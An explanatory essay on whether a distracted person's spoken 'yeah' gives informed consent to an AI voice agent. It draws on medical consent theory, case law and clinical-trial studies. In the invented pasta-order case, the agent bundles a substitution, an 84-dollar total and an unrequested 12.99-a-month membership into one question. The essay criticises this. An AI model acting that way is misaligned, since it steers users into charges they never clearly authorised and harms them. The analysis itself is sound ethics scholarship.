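# Informed Consent by Voice: When Distracted People Authorise AI Agents

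## Giving permission to an AI by voice

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken instructions and acts on them, for example by ordering groceries, booking a table or sending a message. Earlier voice assistants mostly answered questions and set timers, and their mistakes did the user little harm. An agent can spend money or start a subscription, so it needs the user's agreement, which in speech is often a single word. The problem of informed consent by voice is how far to rely on that word as consent when the person saying it is driving, cooking or working and has no screen to check.

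*Voice-first AI* uses speech as its main or only way of communicating with the user. *Ambient AI* listens or senses continuously in the background, without anyone opening it for a particular task. Some systems are both, but an assistant that someone starts by tapping an earbud is only voice-first, and a program that listens to a meeting and writes notes is only ambient, because it mostly shows its results as text.

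More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). That figure includes people who only dictate text or ask for a bedtime story, so it gives little indication of how many let ChatGPT act for them.

### From speech to action

A smart speaker's microphone picks up sound all the time, and a small program on the device compares that sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker by default neither stores audio nor sends it anywhere until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. It then streams the request to Amazon's servers, along with the fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers transcribe the request, carry it out and return a reply. Smart glasses divide the work in a similar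 way to save battery power. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a very low-power chip listens for the wake word while the main processor stays dormant.

The wake word also signals that a sentence is meant for the agent, and users now say it less often. Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word, and joining Alexa+, Amazon's newer and more conversational assistant, turns the mode on for compatible devices. The software must then work out the *addressedness* of the speech it picks up, which is whether the speaker was talking to the agent or to someone else in the room.

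OpenAI has used three designs for processing speech in ChatGPT. The original ChatGPT Voice used a chain of models, called a cascade, in which one model turned speech into text, a language model wrote an answer, and a third model turned the answer into speech. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio directly in a single model, but it took strict turns and relied on silence to tell when the user had finished, so it could mistake a short pause or a background noise for the end of a sentence. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

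A chain is slow, and it loses tone of voice and overlapping speech at the first step because a plain transcript keeps only the words. But an engineer can inspect the transcript afterwards. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, that a single integrated model keeps more of the sound but leaves fewer traces of how it got from the sound to a decision.

The newest systems split the work further. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that in the developer version, released in September 2026, the voice model can pass reasoning and tool calls to a text model from OpenAI or another company. One model may therefore process the spoken "yes" while another places the order. Xu and colleagues warn that each additional handover can lose information about who spoke, how certain the system was and what the user had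 authorised.

To act on a request, the system has to turn its interpretation into a *tool call*, a structured command to another service, such as one to place an order, charge a card or deliver to an address. Xu and colleagues use the term *commitment boundary* for the point where an interpretation stops being provisional because the system has written it into lasting memory, built a plan on it or made it into a command that is eligible to run. They distinguish this from the *endpoint*, when the speaker seems to have stopped talking. A system may start preparing a command before the endpoint, as long as it can still withdraw the command. It may also wait well past the endpoint if it cannot tell who spoke or whether that person is allowed to give the order.

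The time between speech and command can be very short. Xu and colleagues review DuplexSLA, a research model that produces commands while the conversation is still running. On 900 test cases, its mean accuracy was 85.56 per cent with a delay of 0.648 seconds, while a chained system reached 91.33 per cent with a delay of 2.77 seconds. Someone who says "yeah, no, hang on" may well take more than two thirds of a second to reach the "hang on". The test scored only whether the command matched the expected one, so it does not show whether anyone had authorised it.

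When a smart speaker says "done" after acting on a request, it could mean that the command was sent, that the shop accepted it, or that the user got what they wanted. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes. The shop may not accept a command that was sent, and accepting it does not guarantee the result the user wanted. Unless some part of the system checks the result, "done" means only that the request is expected to have succeeded.

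### Where people use voice agents

Voice shopping is most advanced on home speakers. Amazon lets Alexa+ customers order from Grubhub and Uber Eats in one conversation, changing quantities and toppings as they go. In June 2026 it introduced advertisements that customers can buy from by voice. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes Alexa drawing on past conversations to ask whether the customer wants a large pepperoni, then placing the order. Charlotte Maines, who is responsible for content and advertising at Alexa, said that such advertisements "close the gap between intent and action", but people tend to have second thoughts during that gap.

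Both features run on Echo Show devices, which have a screen, and in the food-ordering feature the screen lists every item, its price and the total before the customer buys. In other settings there is no screen, or the person can't reach it. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) gives asking for help while driving as its first example of what voice is for, and describes a "voice-to-action" pattern in which a person states a need and the software completes the task. The property company Zillow is building an assistant that can take a request to find homes within a budget, avoid busy streets and schedule a tour for Saturday. Anyone with earbuds can have a conversation like that with their phone in a pocket. People at a desk may also have their hands busy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reported in July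 that users of the ChatGPT desktop app could now give it tasks aloud, hands-free.

Smart glasses are the fastest-moving case. Yuan and colleagues list twelve models, with release dates from September 2023 to June 2026. Six have no display, so the wearer depends on sound. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that worldwide shipments of glasses without displays grew by 210 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and that shipments in each half of 2025 were more than double those in the same half of 2024.

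Some voice agents work over the telephone, where the caller has no screen. OpenAI reports that Yelp Host, a service that answers calls for businesses, uses GPT-Live-1 to take reservations and food orders. Xu and colleagues describe another commercial product, Yuma Voice AI. According to its maker's documentation, the agent identifies the caller, looks up the order, obtains a spoken confirmation and then changes the address, cancels the order or issues a refund.

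Most of this information comes from the companies that sell the products. It is good evidence of what they offer, but it doesn't reliably show how often people approve a purchase after only hearing the details, or how well they understand what they are approving.

### Instruction, confirmation, permission, authorisation, consent

A short spoken answer can do several different jobs, and the words for those jobs overlap in ordinary speech.

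An *instruction* states what the speaker wants done. Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa* gives the form "Order [item]", which includes no price, brand or delivery date. Alexa puts a selection in the cart, and the customer follows further prompts to complete the purchase.

A *confirmation* is a check that the system heard an instruction correctly. One of OpenAI's sample requests for trying out its voice model gives an order number, "Orbit-742Q", and asks the model to repeat it so that the user can confirm it. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark that tests voice agents on customer-service calls, instructs the agent to have callers spell out names and email addresses letter by letter, which establishes how to write them but doesn't give the agent permission to do anything.

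Shops use the word "confirmation" more broadly. Under the heading "Purchase Confirmation", Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code that customers speak before an order goes through. The code helps prevent accidental orders because reciting it is a deliberate act, but it doesn't show that the speaker knows what the order costs.

*Permission* is a standing rule about who or what may do a certain kind of thing, and someone can grant it long before it is used. The settings in Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* restrict voice orders to household members whose voices the system recognises. A teenager whose voice is recognised has permission to shop by voice, even if she never buys anything. People can also give permission to the software. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports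 that Amazon's Auto-Buy can buy a product automatically once its price falls to a target.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) distinguishes between liking a product and authorising a shopping agent to buy it. The agent in its tests can move up through five steps: recommending an item, shortlisting it, putting it in the cart, going to checkout and buying it. A separate "authorization controller" checks only whether the product information gives positive evidence that the item resolves the user's main concern. If a user has bought the same oat milk for years, the agent has a fair reason to recommend it, but needs more than that history to buy it.

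A person gives *authorisation* when they let an agent take a particular action in their name. Amazon's developer guide *Design the Product Recommendation* includes a clear example in a sample dialogue. Alexa describes a board game, says it costs $20.90 with tax and shipping, and asks whether the customer would like to buy it. The customer's "Yes" authorises only that purchase at that price.

Engineers often use "authorisation" to mean the check inside the software that decides which plans may run. Xu and colleagues mostly use it in this sense when they write that "Recognition is evidence about who spoke; it is not authorization to act." That check is only as good as the human act of giving permission that it relies on, and from here on "authorisation" means that human act.

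*Consent* is a person's voluntary agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. Driving a neighbour's car, for example, wrongs the neighbour unless they have consented to it. A customer who authorises an agent to charge a card is supposed to be consenting to the charge, and usually is, but it is possible to authorise a charge without consenting to it. Suppose the customer in Amazon's dialogue mishears the price as "two dollars and ninety cents" and says "Yes". The system will place the order, so in practice she has authorised it, but it is hard to argue that she consented to pay twenty dollars. Medicine and law have long argued over what else an agreement needs before it counts as *informed*.

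This section considers whether a user's authorisation amounts to consent. It does not cover the consent of other people in the room, whom a microphone may record even though they have asked the agent for nothing. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents a speaking AI participant for video meetings, addresses that separate problem by showing the agent in the participant list and treating the decision to join the meeting as consent.

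### The pasta order

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. Someone has asked a voice agent to order groceries for delivery. They are draining a pot of hot pasta when the agent says, "One item was substituted, the total is 84 dollars, and to keep your slot I'll start the delivery membership, free for 30 days and then 12.99 a month. OK?" They say "yeah". The shop is holding the slot until six o'clock.

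The agent's spoken request is twenty-nine words long and asks the cook to approve three things with a single "OK?": a substitution, the price of the groceries and a membership contract. The agent does not name the item in the substitution. The cook never asked for the membership, but it is tied to the delivery slot, which they presumably do want. If they forget to cancel, the membership will cost about 156 dollars for each paid year, nearly twice the grocery bill. Amazon's board-game dialogue had one product, one total and one question, so "Yes" could refer to only one thing.

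The cook's original request for groceries was an instruction, and the cook may also have given the agent permission to use a stored card. The agent will treat "yeah" as authorisation for everything in the sentence, but it is much less clear whether the cook consented to all of it, especially the membership. "Yeah" is also a weak signal of consent. OpenAI explains that GPT-Live says "mhmm" and "yeah" to show that it is paying attention, and people do the same. A distracted cook who says "yeah" may mean only that they are listening.

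Four questions follow, and a bad answer to any one of them is enough to spoil the authorisation.

1. Did the person hear the request? Water was running into a sink, and their attention was on the pot. They may have caught "84 dollars" and "OK?" and little in between.
2. Did they understand it? A person can hear every word and still take "free for 30 days" to mean that the membership stops after a month.
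3. Did the system recognise the answer correctly? The "yeah" might have been a "nah", or might have come from a child at the table, or might have answered somebody else's question.
4. Was this the time to ask? The cook was holding a pot of boiling water. Unless it was already nearly six, the agent could have waited until the pot was back on the stove.

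## What makes consent informed

The theory of informed consent comes mostly from medicine, where a patient's agreement can turn what would otherwise be battery into permissible surgery. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 declared voluntary consent essential to research on human beings, and since the 1970s bioethicists have debated what such consent involves, including how much a person has to understand before their agreement counts. The same question applies to the cook's "yeah" to a grocery order, though much less is at stake.

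### The standard account

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements. In the pasta order, *disclosure* is what the agent said about the substitution, the total and the membership, and *comprehension* is what the cook took in. *Voluntariness* means nobody forced or manipulated the cook into agreeing. *Competence* is the ability to make this kind of decision. The fifth is the act of agreeing, which some writers call consent and others call decision or authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual test, in which a competent person receives a full disclosure, understands all of it, and agrees voluntarily on that basis.

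In the chapter "The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence", Faden and Beauchamp (1986) suspected that the field agreed on this list more than on anything else, but they rejected it as a definition. A doctor about to have a routine operation can give well-informed consent without any disclosure, because she already knows what will happen. Similarly, a cook who had paid for a delivery membership for years could give informed consent to renewing it after hearing only its name.

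Faden and Beauchamp also treat competence as the ability to do a particular task at a particular time. The same person may be able to judge a simple procedure but not a complicated one, or may lose the ability during an illness and regain it later. The cook is a competent adult by any ordinary test, but draining a pot makes it harder to listen, so comprehension is the element of consent most at risk.

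### Authorising something and satisfying a rule

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. A person gives an *autonomous authorisation* when they intentionally authorise someone to do something, and do so with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. *Effective consent* is any agreement that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form.

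Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old named Carol decides, after detailed talks with the transplant team, to give her twin sister a kidney. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one. The opposite could happen under a North Carolina statute they cite, which treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Amazon's spoken purchase code is the same type of rule.

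For Faden and Beauchamp, to authorise an action is to take on responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out, while understanding that one is doing so. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders assents without authorising anything. A cook who says "yeah" to mean "I'm listening" has not authorised anything either, and a cook who says it to make the voice stop probably hasn't.

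A shop cannot directly observe whether a customer has really authorised a purchase, so it needs rules for what counts as consent. According to Faden and Beauchamp, one set of rules is morally better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have really authorised something, and lets through fewer who have not. Treating every "yeah" as a yes would turn away almost nobody but let through many mistakes. Requiring a code for every carton of milk would block some customers who knew exactly what they wanted.

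Faden and Beauchamp reserved the term "informed consent" for medicine and research. They granted that it could also cover withdrawing money from an account or hiring an agent, but thought no significant document had used it so broadly. Applying their test to a grocery order therefore extends their theory, but only slightly, since understanding, intention and freedom from control also matter when people buy things.

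### What a doctor has to disclose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient. The *professional standard* requires the information that doctors customarily give. The *reasonable person standard* requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the *individual standard* requires whatever the particular patient, given their own values, would find relevant.

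In the United States, the best-known departure from the professional standard was *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 federal appeals court decision. The court required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, whether or not doctors customarily disclosed them.

British law relied on professional custom for longer. Under the *Sidaway* decision of the mid-1980s, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court reverses informed consent ruling* (2015) explains, a patient could not sue a doctor in negligence for leaving out a risk if other reasonable doctors would have left it out too. The UK Supreme Court changed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery has diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely and brings a 9–10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a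 vaginal delivery. Her doctor did not mention the risk. According to the Legal Action Group's case summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, this was because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The complication occurred and left her son with serious disabilities.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in the treatment they recommend, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

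These rules bind doctors, and consumer law has its own rules for shops, but the medical rules are a useful check on the agent's request. Under the professional standard, the agent would only have to say what other shopping agents say. A reasonable person would want to know the monthly price, which the agent gave, and probably how to cancel, which it left out. The individual standard could require more. The agent never named the substituted item, and if it has a record that the cook is allergic to nuts, that name may be the most important fact in the order.

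A doctor could meet any of these disclosure standards and still leave the patient confused. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that US law should put less emphasis on technical disclosure and require doctors to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

### The argument against the distracted yes

Suppose that comprehension really is necessary. Then there is a short argument against relying on the cook's answer:

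1. Valid consent requires understanding the material facts.
2. A distracted person often lacks that understanding.
3. So a distracted person's yes often fails as an autonomous authorisation, even if it is enough to make the software act.

The argument works only if "the material facts" means the same thing throughout. If those facts are few and simple (groceries, 84 dollars), the cook may well have understood them while holding the pot. If they include the renewal date, the yearly cost and how to cancel, the cook has almost certainly missed some, but someone sitting quietly at a table might have missed some too. A longer list makes it easier to show that distracted people fall short, but it also makes it less plausible that valid consent requires understanding everything on it.

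### How much people understand in calm settings

The best evidence on how well people ordinarily understand what they agree to comes from clinical trials, where participants normally receive an explanation and a written form first. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. They left out studies of people with cognitive deficits and studies that tried to improve understanding, so their figures describe usual practice.

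| What participants had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Some patients would get a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

About three quarters of participants understood the most basic points, but only about half understood how the trial worked. When asked, 54.9 per cent could name a risk, and understanding had not improved in thirty years.

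*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews 14 studies, selected because they published their questionnaires and tested what participants knew, not how well informed they felt. The results were not pooled, and they vary widely. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10 per cent among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 per cent in one group in a US study of an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 7 per cent of participants knew about side effects, while in a study in Botswana 87 to 94 per cent knew the risks. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska write in their abstract that only a small minority understood risks or randomisation, but several of the studies in their own table report clear majorities.

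Nearly all of these 14 studies tested memory, in one case up to five years after the person had agreed, so people who answered wrongly may still have understood when they consented. Only one study let participants consult the consent document, which a cook listening to a voice agent can't do. In that study, 96.6 per cent of those who found the right passage answered correctly about benefits, compared with about 35 per cent of those who didn't.

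People understand shorter, simpler material better. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) had 275 Romanian adults read an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and then answer eight questions about it. The average score was 6.81. Most participants had degrees and none faced a real decision, but the result suggests people can follow a plain request when they can read it undisturbed.

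People are not very good at judging whether they have understood. Among the Romanian participants, the correlation between how well they thought they understood and how well they scored was only 0.35. In the Argentine study, 51.4 per cent of patients rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14.3 per cent had a high level of knowledge. The cook's answer to "did you get all that?" would therefore be weak evidence of understanding, which is one reason some doctors ask patients to explain a treatment back in their own words.

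None of these figures measures how often busy people misunderstand spoken orders. Membership terms are simpler than randomisation, but the cook had only one sentence, while trial participants had a form and a conversation. The trials do show that telling people something, even calmly, is weak evidence that they have understood it. Distraction is unlikely to improve understanding, so the claim that distracted people often lack it looks sound, but the claim that valid consent requires understanding is now harder to defend.

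### Would a strict standard void most consent?

If valid consent requires understanding everything material, a large share of the people in clinical trials never validly consented, and researchers have been wronging them for decades. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), point out that hardly anyone behaves as if this were true. They describe a study in which an expert panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of tissue samples for research. A third of potential participants still did not understand all of these facts after reviewing the information and retaking the test, but many of the experts hesitated to turn them away.

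Faden and Beauchamp answer that informed consent requires only *substantial* understanding, which they think many patients already reach. Other philosophers have concluded that the requirement itself is wrong.

Millum and Bromwich argue that the information a person must be able to get from a consent request differs from the information they must understand. Suppose a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B, and perhaps some unknown ones. If there is a further risk, C, that nobody knows about, the volunteer's consent is valid, but if the researcher knows about C and hides it, the consent is invalid. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, so the difference must lie in the researcher's conduct. By hiding C, the researcher takes control of the volunteer's decision. To avoid this, she must disclose any information she has that she has reason to think is relevant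 and judges the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) sets a much lower bar for understanding. It argues that a person must understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she is asking about the traffic, his "yes" is not consent. If he hears her correctly, his consent can be valid even if he does not know the risks.

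This theory is lenient towards the agent about the groceries, since a cook who knows they are agreeing to the order has consented to it even if they know nothing about the shop's refund policy. It is stricter about the membership. By agreeing to that, the cook would give up a claim not to be charged 12.99 a month, so on a natural reading of the theory the charge is part of what they are consenting to. A cook who caught only "84 dollars" and "OK?" has consented to a charge of 84 dollars at most. So even one of the least demanding theories of consent supports a narrower form of the argument against the distracted yes, namely that a person who has missed what they are agreeing to has not agreed to it.

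Millum and Bromwich allow that someone with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may be blameless for going ahead. But they warn that continuing to use a method of communication known to fail, when better ones are available, can also amount to control over the decision. A company that knows its customers are often cooking or driving should take that warning seriously.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks consent sometimes requires more than knowing what the other person wants to do. In one case, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, and waiting for engineers carries a 10 per cent risk of death. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic mimes the move and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The refugee knows what the medic wants to do, and the medic has hidden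 nothing. Yet the thumbs-up cannot justify the move, because the refugee doesn't know the risk or the alternatives. Dougherty concludes that if we know someone agreed only because they were badly placed to choose, we cannot rely on their agreement.

Chosen ignorance is different, because someone who ticks a box without reading reasonably short terms takes responsibility for not knowing them. So it matters why the cook missed hearing about the membership. A cook who says "whatever, just order it" has chosen not to listen, and for minor details their consent may stand, but a cook who could not hear over the tap made no such choice. Dougherty also holds that a refusal can count in conditions where an agreement would not. A distracted "nah" should therefore stop the order, even if a distracted "yeah" is not enough to start the membership.

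Several recent philosophers reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that consent can be valid if a person realises they have understood poorly and responds sensibly, for instance by deciding to go ahead anyway. That would cover a cook who says "I missed some of that, but fine", but not one who wrongly believes they heard everything. The studies of self-assessment suggest that such people are common.

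Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) treats consent as a waiver. A person who consents sets aside, for a particular purpose, a standing rule against a wrong such as assault or deceit. Philosophers differ over how much understanding this takes. Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring a good deal, because consent depends on successful communication between the two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them as requiring less where risks are concerned, namely that people have ready access to the information in case they suspect abuse. In the pasta order, a waiver would cover the 84-dollar charge that both sides had in mind. An itemised receipt on the cook's phone would help the cook catch a mistake, but it would not count as consent to a membership the cook never agreed to.

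Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, reject autonomous authorisation as the test of valid consent in clinical research and propose fairness instead. If researchers treat a volunteer fairly, the consent can be valid even though the volunteer understood little. On their view, an offer undermines voluntariness only if it unfairly takes options away. This test depends more on how the shop behaved than on what the cook understood. The offer took nothing away if membership was always a condition of the delivery slot, but if the shop had already promised the slot and then charged the cook to keep it, the offer was unfair even if the cook heard every word. Putting three questions into one "OK?" looks unfair in either case, because it gives the cook no easy way to accept the groceries and refuse the membership.

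Fairness is not the only requirement, though. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation but sees that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk, she ought to explain it again, even though she has already treated the patient fairly.

Millum and Bromwich separate the requirements for valid consent from a duty of care, which grows with the stakes. In their example, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor describes a trial that will put an experimental device in his brain. His consent may be valid, since he realises that surgeons will open his skull, but it would still be wrong to enrol him without checking whether he understands the dangers. In a very low-risk study, the researchers could accept much weaker understanding.

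Some accounts of consent tie its requirements to the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes requirements that become stricter as an intervention becomes riskier, more private or more controversial, and as the practitioner has more of a conflict of interest and less supervision. Any such scale is hard to apply in an emergency, because the stakes are higher and there is less time to explain.

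The agent's single question covers three decisions with different stakes. Swapping one brand of tinned tomatoes for another is nearly trivial, so a distracted "yeah" is enough unless someone has an allergy. The cook was expecting a grocery bill, so they need to do little more than hear the 84 dollars correctly. The membership is a recurring charge that the cook didn't request and the shop profits from, so the agent should ask about it separately and have some evidence that the cook understood the monthly cost.

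## Medical consent given in pain, in a hurry or in passing

Doctors often need an answer from someone who can't give the question their full attention. A woman in labour may have to decide about an epidural between contractions, and a patient having a heart attack may have to decide whether to join a drug trial just before an urgent procedure. Researchers have later asked many of these patients what they took in. Pain and morphine affect people differently from the distraction of cooking, and the medical stakes are far higher, but some of the answers also apply to someone who authorises an AI agent while making dinner.

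### Labour

An epidural relieves labour pain with drugs injected near the spine. It carries risks such as headaches and nerve damage, so the anaesthetist must explain it and obtain consent, sometimes from a woman who is already in severe pain. Nitzani, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour*, interviewed 14 first-time mothers at a large NHS hospital, most of them within four days of the birth. Most had received a leaflet about the risks immediately before they formally consented, when pain made it hard to read. Several told the anaesthetist they had read it when they had not, because they didn't want to delay the epidural. One remembered skimming it and answering, "Yeah I read it." When the anaesthetist asked if she had questions, she said no for the same reason.

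The anaesthetist asked two sensible questions, and the patient gave the answers that would end the conversation soonest. A cook who wants the agent to stop talking has a similar motive.

Most of the women who requested an epidural did so before they were in severe pain, because they expected it, so they had largely made up their minds by the time the anaesthetist arrived. That makes their late "yes" look sounder than it would on its own, although most of the women also felt that nobody had properly discussed the alternatives. A few received the leaflet soon after admission, and some of them said the extra time had helped them decide. The sample was small (14 women, 12 of them with degrees), and the researchers had no recordings to compare with the women's memories.

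Asking a woman in labour to join a trial is harder to justify, since the research may not benefit her. Alvarez, Hotton and colleagues (2023), in *Women's and midwives' views on the optimum process for informed consent*, studied recruitment at a Bristol hospital for a trial of the OdonAssist, an inflatable device that helps to deliver a baby. They interviewed 25 women and six research midwives, and recorded recruitment discussions. Although the trial team gave out leaflets from the twentieth week of pregnancy, 15 women said they first heard of the trial when they came in to give birth. When interviewed about two weeks after the birth, none of the women recruited in labour could recall the discussion. An epidural did not help much, because women who were no longer in pain were exhausted.

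Forgetting is weak evidence of misunderstanding, and women recruited before labour were also vague about the details. The women's reactions to a fictional case are more informative. They rarely criticised the timing of their own recruitment, but they objected when the interviewer described "Libby", who first hears of the trial while having contractions every four minutes and must answer twenty minutes later. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that people speak more freely about a fictional patient. Four months into recruitment, the trial team stopped approaching women in labour who didn't already know about the study.

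Bad timing can also lead people to refuse when they otherwise might not have. None of the five women who declined the Bristol trial had received information beforehand, and most of them said they would have considered taking part if they had.

The person asking for consent may not notice a problem. Alvarez and colleagues describe an earlier trial, Got-it, which recruited women whose placenta had not come out after birth. The researchers found consent easy to obtain, but women later said they had not fully absorbed the information, especially the risks.

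Other evidence is more favourable to consent in labour. *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials* (Vernon, Alfirevic and Weeks, 2006) describes a Canadian survey by Jackson and colleagues of 60 women in active labour who had not yet had an epidural. All of them had at least a moderate understanding of its risks. Pain, anxiety, opioids and the length of labour made no measurable difference, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that women in labour were as able to give informed consent as other patients. Vernon and colleagues also cite a study in which women remembered the risks about as well as other patients did, however much pain they reported. Even so, the women in Jackson's survey gave an average score of 8 out of 10 to the idea that doctors should discuss the risks before labour.

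These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a woman may be able to understand a card that she never reads. Jackson and colleagues asked whether women in labour could understand the risks, while Nitzani and colleagues asked what had happened on a ward where the patient wanted pain relief as soon as possible.

### Capacity and attention

*Capacity* is the legal term for competence. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* treats people as unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information for only a short time can be enough. The inability must result from an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in how it functions, either of which can be temporary. The law presumes that people have capacity, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all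 practicable steps to help them do so have failed.

The cook almost certainly passes this test, and only needs to put the pot down and listen.

Consent during labour is less clear-cut. Alvarez and colleagues hold that being in labour is not enough reason to assume a woman lacks capacity, but both the women and the midwives they interviewed thought labour could impair decision-making. One woman in Nitzani's study accepted an epidural after taking pethidine, an opioid, and remembered the moment as "a blur". Her case differs from that of someone distracted by a running tap, because opioids may temporarily affect the ability to decide and the tap only competes for attention.

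If a patient lacks capacity, somebody else may have to decide in the patient's best interests, but nobody gains the right to decide for a capable person just because that person isn't listening. Whoever is asking should get the person's attention or ask again later.

Staff can also check a patient's capacity without learning whether she was paying attention. Most of the women in Nitzani's study said that the anaesthetist had not checked their understanding. One who thought the staff had done so remembered them asking for her name, date of birth and what treatment she was getting. Her answers could show that she was awake and that they had the right patient, but she could have given them without hearing any of the risks. Similarly, a shopping agent that recognises the account holder's voice can't tell from that alone whether the person is paying attention.

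### Heart attacks

Treatment for STEMI, the most urgent kind of heart attack, has to begin quickly. Researchers comparing treatments therefore have little time to explain a trial to the patient, who may be frightened, in pain and on morphine.

Williams, French and White (2003), in *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction*, studied 399 patients eligible for the HERO-2 drug trial at 16 hospitals in New Zealand and Australia. Only 63 of 346 patients, or 18 per cent, read the information sheet before agreeing or refusing. The sheet required the reading level of an eighteen-year-old in the last year of school, and only 22 per cent of patients had any education beyond secondary school. Williams and colleagues also assessed whether 145 patients were competent to make an autonomous decision, placing 75 in the lowest grade and judging 26 not competent to consent.

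The patients were more confident in their own understanding. Among those who agreed to take part, 89 per cent reported good or partial comprehension, compared with 70 per cent of those who refused. The procedure satisfied the regulations for clinical trials, but Williams and colleagues concluded that it did not suit most patients. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the hospitals were obtaining effective consent from many people who may not have autonomously authorised their participation.

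A Swedish trial tried a more realistic way of obtaining consent. It compared two familiar blood-thinning drugs, heparin and bivalirudin, in patients who urgently needed an artery opened. Patients with STEMI, a more urgent kind of heart attack, gave spoken consent in front of a witness beforehand and written consent afterwards, while patients with a less urgent kind signed first. *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (Olsson, Ring and colleagues, 2020) reports how 414 participants answered four questions when the trial's nurses telephoned them a week later.

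| What participants told the nurses | Share |
|---|---|
| They remembered being asked to join | 94% |
| They did not want more information | 88% |
| They wanted researchers to ask before enrolling them | 68% |
| They had no preference about when researchers asked | 27% |
| They would rather have joined first and heard about it later | 5% |

Of those who remembered the request, 85 per cent felt positive about it and 3 per cent felt negative. Olsson and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to ask for spoken consent during a heart attack. The survey supports only the narrower claim that most people who agreed were glad to be asked. It did not test what they had understood, and it left out everyone who had refused. Olsson and colleagues note that in the HERO-2 study, 61 per cent of those who refused thought they had too little time to consider, compared with 25 per cent of those who agreed.

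### Two-stage and deferred consent

The Swedish procedure for STEMI uses *two-stage consent*. The patient hears a short explanation and can refuse before the trial begins, then gives fuller consent once the emergency is over. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* describes a Canadian trial that relied even more on speech. Ambulance staff read a script aloud on the way to hospital, with nothing for the patient to look at, and a research nurse sought written consent within 72 hours.

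In a trial of sodium nitrite in heart attacks, patients who are anxious or have taken opiates first sign a brief form. The *Protocol* acknowledges that this consent may not be "fully" informed, so the researchers ask for consent again once patients have regained full capacity.

Researchers can also start informing patients before an emergency. Vernon and colleagues describe the Release trial, which tested a treatment for retained placenta, a complication that follows about 2 per cent of births and is diagnosed thirty minutes after the baby arrives. Every pregnant woman received a short introduction to the trial at her first antenatal visit and could look up more. If the complication occurred, the researcher first asked the woman's own midwife or doctor whether it was appropriate to approach her. The woman then received the details and repeated the main points back before signing. The drawback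 is that about 98 per cent of women learned about a complication they did not go on to have.

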